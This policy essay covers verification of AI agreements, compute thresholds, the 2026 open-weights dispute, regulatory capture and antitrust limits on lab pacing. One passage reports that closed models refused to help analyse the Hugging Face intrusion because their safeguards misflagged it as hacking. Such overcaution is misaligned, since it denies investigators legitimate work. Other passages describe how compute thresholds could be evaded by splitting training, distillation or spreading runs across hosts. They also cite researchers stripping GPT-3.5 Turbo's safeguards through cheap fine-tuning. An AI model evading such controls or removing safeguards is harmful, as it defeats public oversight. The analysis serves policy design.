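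Until they work, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Their agreement could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, so that inspectors could distinguish ordinary use from forbidden training. If inspectors still couldn't tell the difference, the agreement would require the owner to switch the chips off, and somebody would have to keep checking that they stayed off. Switching chips off needs little new technology, but the owner can't use them for anything useful while they are off.

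Whistleblowers can expose violations without any new technology. An engineer may know about a secret training run that sensors missed, or know that inspectors received false records. Governments would have to give employees a safe way to report to foreigners and protect them afterwards. That is a lot to expect of a country that treats its AI research as a national secret, since it might see the same employee as a spy.

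Political resistance may delay inspections longer than technical problems do. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, notes that negotiators spent a decade on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He argues that governments should start designing AI verification early, and that it has to cover the places where the risks are, not just countries that already trust one another. Open weights let outsiders test some rival models without permission, but they don't give access to a rival's data centre.

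### Getting under a compute threshold

Even a perfect record of large training runs would miss much of what makes open models more capable. Scher and colleagues would require approval for runs above 10²² operations. If a developer gave a published model ten rounds of further training, each using 9 × 10²¹ operations, the total would be nine times the threshold, but no single round would reach it. A rule could add up the rounds if one developer did them all. But with open weights, ten groups in ten countries could each improve the previous group's model and publish the result. To add up those rounds, inspectors would need a training history that the weights file doesn't contain.

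Developers can also get round the threshold through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek's experiment with 800,000 examples probably would have stayed below 10²² operations, but training R1, which supplied the examples, took about 400 times that figure. Lawmakers could count the training of every model that contributed to the new one, but then a hobbyist who made a tiny change to a very large open model would also be over the limit.

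Rented chips make it harder to know whom to inspect. A company in Beijing can train on machines in Malaysia that belong to a firm from a third country, and all three governments may assume that one of the others is checking. The hosting company knows what its customer pays for but may not know what they are computing or who is behind the account. A developer could also spread a training run across several hosts. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored needs about two years to reach their upper limit of 10²⁴ operations. Fifty of them would need only two weeks if they worked together perfectly, though slow connections between them would make it take longer.

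Honest mistakes could also hide a breach. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and R1 about 4 × 10²⁴, so an estimate five times too low would make either model appear to be within the limit.

### Which promises could outsiders check?

The answer depends more on what a developer promises than on whether it publishes its weights. In the table, "institute" means a government testing body.

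| Promise | Open developer | Closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Home institute tests the model and records the file's fingerprint; foreign institutes repeat the tests after publication | Home institute tests the model; foreign institutes need access to the same version or have to trust the result |
| Withhold models above a danger threshold | Anyone can prove a breach from the published weights, but too late to reverse it; finding unpublished models takes inspectors or insiders | Institutes can test the public service, and the developer can withdraw it after a breach; finding unreleased models takes inspectors or insiders |
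| Cap training | Chip inventories, data-centre inspections, training records and whistleblowers; the weights show the model's size but not how much data went into it | The same methods, without the weights as a partial check |
| Report incidents | Victims, hosting companies and security firms supply most of the evidence, because the developer can't see private use | Inspectors compare the developer's reports with its usage logs, and with what victims and employees tell them |

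## Would shared rules shut open developers out of the market?

Some shared rules would shut open developers out. If a rule requires every developer to monitor its users, or to withdraw a model when a regulator asks, Anthropic can comply, but Moonshot can't unless it stops publishing weights. A free test before release puts little burden on an open developer unless the model turns out to be dangerous. Critics of safety coordination often call both kinds of rule regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. They made that charge loudly in July 2026, in an argument where nearly everyone had money at stake.

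### What each side wrote in July

On 20 July, four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that American officials were reviving old plans against Chinese open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who didn't want to stifle innovation blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that the options in 2026 also included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

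An unnamed source also told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The claim is damning if true, but Axios didn't name the labs. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an expert said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such, and that the worry was only about Chinese ones.

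The industry letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. By 3 August it had more than 270. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many outsiders look for flaws. They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. They ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

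The letter never mentions China, although the threat to Chinese models prompted it. In a separate letter, start-up founders more directly asked the White House for "continued access" to open models already available worldwide, according to Homeland Security Today's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*.

Anthropic didn't sign, and Amodei published its reply on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

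The two texts are closer than the coverage suggested. The signatories and Amodei both oppose a ban, and both want targeted legal and commercial measures against illegitimate distillation. They disagree mainly about testing. Amodei wants to test models before any harm occurs, while the signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The signatories' position is hard to reconcile with their admission that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, because waiting for a demonstrated harm means acting after the weights have been released.

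Officials moved towards both sides. The Decoder reports that after the outcry they turned to making American models more competitive. In November the government partly met Amodei's first request by requiring overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

### Who stood to gain

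Anthropic sells closed models, and Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he wrote that this had never been his goal. His chip and distillation measures would also hold back his Chinese rivals. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the distillation policy an indirect way of eliminating Anthropic's main open competitors. It suggests that companies take complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets. The commission, as a neutral body, would at least have to examine the evidence, but it may have no grounds to act if distillation only breaches a company's terms of service.

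The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the three biggest companies missing from the open-weights letter at launch, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Signing was easy because the letter places no obligations on the companies that sign it.

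The letter's defenders also had commercial interests. Many start-ups build their products on free models, Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines. iFeng's *我们需要警惕一种情形* (2026), a column that a user posted on a Chinese news site, makes this case with figures it attributes to Hock Tan, who runs the chip company Broadcom. By those figures, open and closed models each process about half of all tokens, but closed models bring in about $120 billion a year and open ones $30 billion. The columnist argues that most of the $30 billion goes to American hosts instead of the Chinese developers. That may be right, but the columnist also puts the cost of running open models at about $100 billion, so the hosts can't all be making large profits, though the chip sellers are paid whether or not the hosts profit.

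The same columnist thinks that both American camps want the United States to control AI, one through chips and clouds, the other through licences for frontier models. Chinese state media criticised only Anthropic. In China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), Li Yang described the security argument as cover for a closed business model. Li's best example is the attack on Hugging Face. Closed models refused to help analyse the intrusion because their safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking, so the investigators completed the analysis with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Li is less fair to Amodei, endorsing the view that he accepts open models provided they aren't Chinese, when Amodei wrote that the risk of misuse is the same wherever an open model comes from. But Amodei's other two measures do single out China, so a Chinese reader has some reason to doubt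 that the tests would be neutral.

### How a neutral rule can favour closed models

A shared rule can keep open developers out of the market even if it doesn't mention model weights. Suppose regulators allow a release only if the model gives useful help with at most 1% of dangerous requests. Two developers have the same model, which helps with 60% of them when it has no safeguards. Each adds a filter that blocks 99% of these answers, which lowers the figure to 0.6%. The closed developer passes, but the open developer fails because its users can remove the filter, so the tester has to count the full 60%.

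The Spanish technology site Xataka, drawing on an analysis by VentureBeat, applies this reasoning to Amodei's September essay on pacing. A closed developer can certify a model because it controls every copy, but an open developer can't promise anything about copies that other people have changed. Amodei's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* has the same problem. It compares AI models to aeroplanes and proposes that the government be able to block or reverse a release that fails to meet safety standards. The government could block the release of an open model, but it couldn't reverse the release once it had happened.

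Unequal results aren't enough to prove capture. In the example, the open model is more dangerous to the public, and a regulator with no ties to the industry would probably treat it differently too. The objection holds when the burden is larger than the difference in danger justifies. A duty to log every user would shut out a harmless open model along with a harmful one, and a duty to keep retesting might do the same. Axios reported that Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months. A developer could withdraw a closed model after a bad result on the second test, but retesting an open model would mostly just add an expense, possibly after the developer had stopped earning anything from it.

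Fixed costs favour large companies whether or not they publish weights. If tests and paperwork cost $10 million, that is about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in the summer, and 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million a year. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, adds that a "DMV for AI" (after the American office that issues driving licences) would delay models' release until they were approved. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, though he grants that big chains find the rules easier to follow. His comparison is reassuring about regulation in general, but training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, so AI has fewer competitors to lose.

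The history is also mixed. When California considered SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, critics said it would damage open models. But Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it too, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If strict rules favored the largest developers, we would expect those companies to be more supportive, though they may have preferred no rules at all.

### Who gets to set the limits

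Amodei's essay also calls for frontier companies in democracies to agree to limit the pace of progress, but American competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output.

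Safety may not be a valid defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once told the US Supreme Court that competing on price would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes worry inside the labs about antitrust liability, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation they permit.

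Felstead shows how the legal risk grows with the strength of the agreement. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is hardly any risk, but also little reason for the others to follow. Each lab could instead sign a separate contract with a common auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That is easier to defend than a formal pact, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. A formal pact carries the most risk because the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make it work would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

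An exemption would remove the danger for the labs but create a new one for everyone else. Xataka's example is Mistral, which had just raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion by selling Europeans independence through open weights. Under an American certificate scheme, Mistral would be subject to limits set by the labs without having a say in them.

That depends on whether the rules also bind developers who didn't agree to them. If four leading labs agree to slow only themselves down, an outside developer such as Mistral gains, just as an oil producer outside a cartel gains when the members cut production. Amodei made this argument in an August post archived by The Code, writing that his preferred form of pacing would restrain only the very best models, so it would hurt the frontier labs and help their challengers, including open ones. He leaves out what the labs might gain. They spend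 heavily to outdo one another, and a pact to spend less could raise their profits. Outsiders would lose if cloud companies refused to host models without the pact's certificate, or if a government turned the labs' private standards into law.

Felstead prefers a statute to an exemption from competition law, and warns that a general exemption could become cover for ordinary collusion. A company that stops because the law requires it isn't conspiring with anyone, and a legislature can hear from Mistral and the start-ups before it votes. Under an international agreement, governments could likewise negotiate the limits and each write them into its own law.

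Large labs would still lobby over shared rules. According to Fortune (2026), in late July Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed and edited the White House's draft framework for testing models. The framework then aimed at closed models, probably including all of theirs, and left out open ones. So in this case, access to the draft didn't lead to a rule against open developers. The White House said it was consulting many more companies, which may be part of the reason.

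### Countries that rely on free models

Since the June order against Fable 5, the British government has begun studying how losing access to the best American models would affect its economy, according to Kahn's newsletter. Britain has its own AI hardware and investment funds, but many countries have much less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites one count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs.

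A government in one of the other countries can download a small open model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local languages. No foreign government can switch it off afterwards. That permanence worries safety researchers, but it makes the model valuable to the government. Having one model doesn't guarantee access to future ones, however. Beijing was considering export restrictions that could cover open weights, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), and a country that had relied on Qwen would have no say in that decision.

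These countries would lose a lot from a general ban on open models but little from a rule that held back only the most dangerous releases, since few of them need a model that can break into a power grid. If an agreement kept some weights private, its members could offer other countries hosted access to those models and promise not to cut it off in a trade dispute.

### Testing "The Open-Weight Paradox"

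Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, goes further and argues that restricting open weights may make people less safe, because those who lose access keep using AI in other ways. Some turn to unofficial copies, some become dependent on foreign clouds, and some move to providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. Activity that was partly auditable then becomes impossible to audit. Gomes applies this claim only to restrictions that come "without governed alternatives", and accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities.

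The argument needs two quantities that Gomes doesn't estimate. Let s be the share of use that moves to unsupervised alternatives after a restriction, and r the danger of that use compared with the use it replaced. If the rest stops or moves somewhere well supervised, the restriction backfires only when:

s × r > 1

If 40% of use moves to alternatives and the rest ends, total harm rises only if the alternatives are more than 2.5 times as dangerous. That seems unlikely for someone who already ran open weights at home, because nobody was supervising that use. It is more plausible for a company that rents K3 from a careful American host and would switch to a careless one abroad, but ordinary companies weren't the main danger.

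Gomes's evidence for displacement is indirect. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $31,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, while a frontier cluster can hold hundreds of thousands. Both cases show people evading restrictions, but not that the restrictions made matters worse.

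Displacement also requires an open model that users can still get. An American ban on K3 would leave it on servers everywhere else, so Gomes's argument works well against such a ban. But if every developer able to build a dangerous model agreed to keep its weights private, users would have no open equivalent to move to until more developers caught up. The paradox therefore supports a shared rule over a national one.

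Gomes also argues that closed models are vulnerable. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it through the company's own service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Keeping weights private therefore isn't enough to protect a model's safeguards. But OpenAI can screen the examples customers send or stop offering fine-tuning, while developers can't do either for a model whose weights they have published.

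Gomes proposes building the controls into new AI chips. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly to an authority, and several countries would have to approve any decision to restrict a chip. Old chips would keep working without these controls for years. Gomes acknowledges that governments could use the controls to suppress competitors or legitimate research, and that a remote off-switch might put off even allies.

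A bigger problem is that the plan falls short of its own goal of safe openness. One of its rules would tie each of the most capable models to approved installations, so that nobody could copy it without permission. A model that people can't copy freely is no longer open-weight in any useful sense. Gomes's plan would therefore restrict openness at the frontier, with the chip enforcing the restriction instead of the developer. It would provide safe openness mainly for weaker models, which most people in the July dispute didn't want to restrict anyway.

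### Which rules meet the objection

| Rule | Effect on open developers | Does it meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese open models | Removes rivals whatever their models can do | No |
| Duty to monitor users or recall any model | Impossible to meet with published weights | No |
| Limits that leading labs set under a broad antitrust exemption | Harmless if they bind only the members, otherwise set by rivals | Only if outsiders stay free |
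| Tests for companies above a certain revenue | Spares small companies | Yes, but may miss a dangerous free model |
| Tests above a certain training compute | Spares most small developers | Largely, but may miss efficient followers |
| Free tests against a fixed danger threshold | Blocks only models that are dangerous once published | Yes, below the threshold |

The usual reply to the charge of regulatory capture is to exempt small developers, and Amodei relies on it heavily. In his August post he said that California's SB 53 leaves out companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This slightly overstates the exemption, because smaller developers of very large models still have to report serious incidents. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger when a model is free, since it can be on servers all over the world while its developer earns almost nothing from it.

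Capability is a better trigger, but it is less favorable to open developers than Amodei suggests. He says Anthropic has argued for stricter tests at the frontier than behind it. That helps challengers and makes sense for risks that only the newest systems pose. But the threshold has to stay fixed for help with biological weapons, which is just as dangerous when it comes from a model behind the frontier.

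The cost of the tests is easier to fix. A government could run a short screening test for free and give the full test only to models that come near the threshold. It could also publish the criteria and set itself a deadline, which would clear most of Sacks's queue. The July signatories already want public money for shared evaluation tools, so they should find this part of Anthropic's plan the easiest to accept. Just Security lists several possible testers, including an industry body of the kind Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed, government-vetted auditors and a neutral international agency. The choice matters because the industry body would be the easiest for large labs to dominate, and Chinese developers would have little reason to trust it.

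Above the threshold, an open developer can't simply add a filter, so it is still worse off than a closed developer with the same model. The open developer can instead remove the dangerous knowledge and try again, or offer the model only as a hosted service. Nobody has found a way to equalize that part of the burden without ignoring the difference in risk.

The commercial effect depends on where governments set the threshold. Based on the cyber tests alone, a threshold at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have let Moonshot publish K3, while GLM-5.3 would have been a close call. Mythos Preview itself would have reached the threshold months before any open model came near it.
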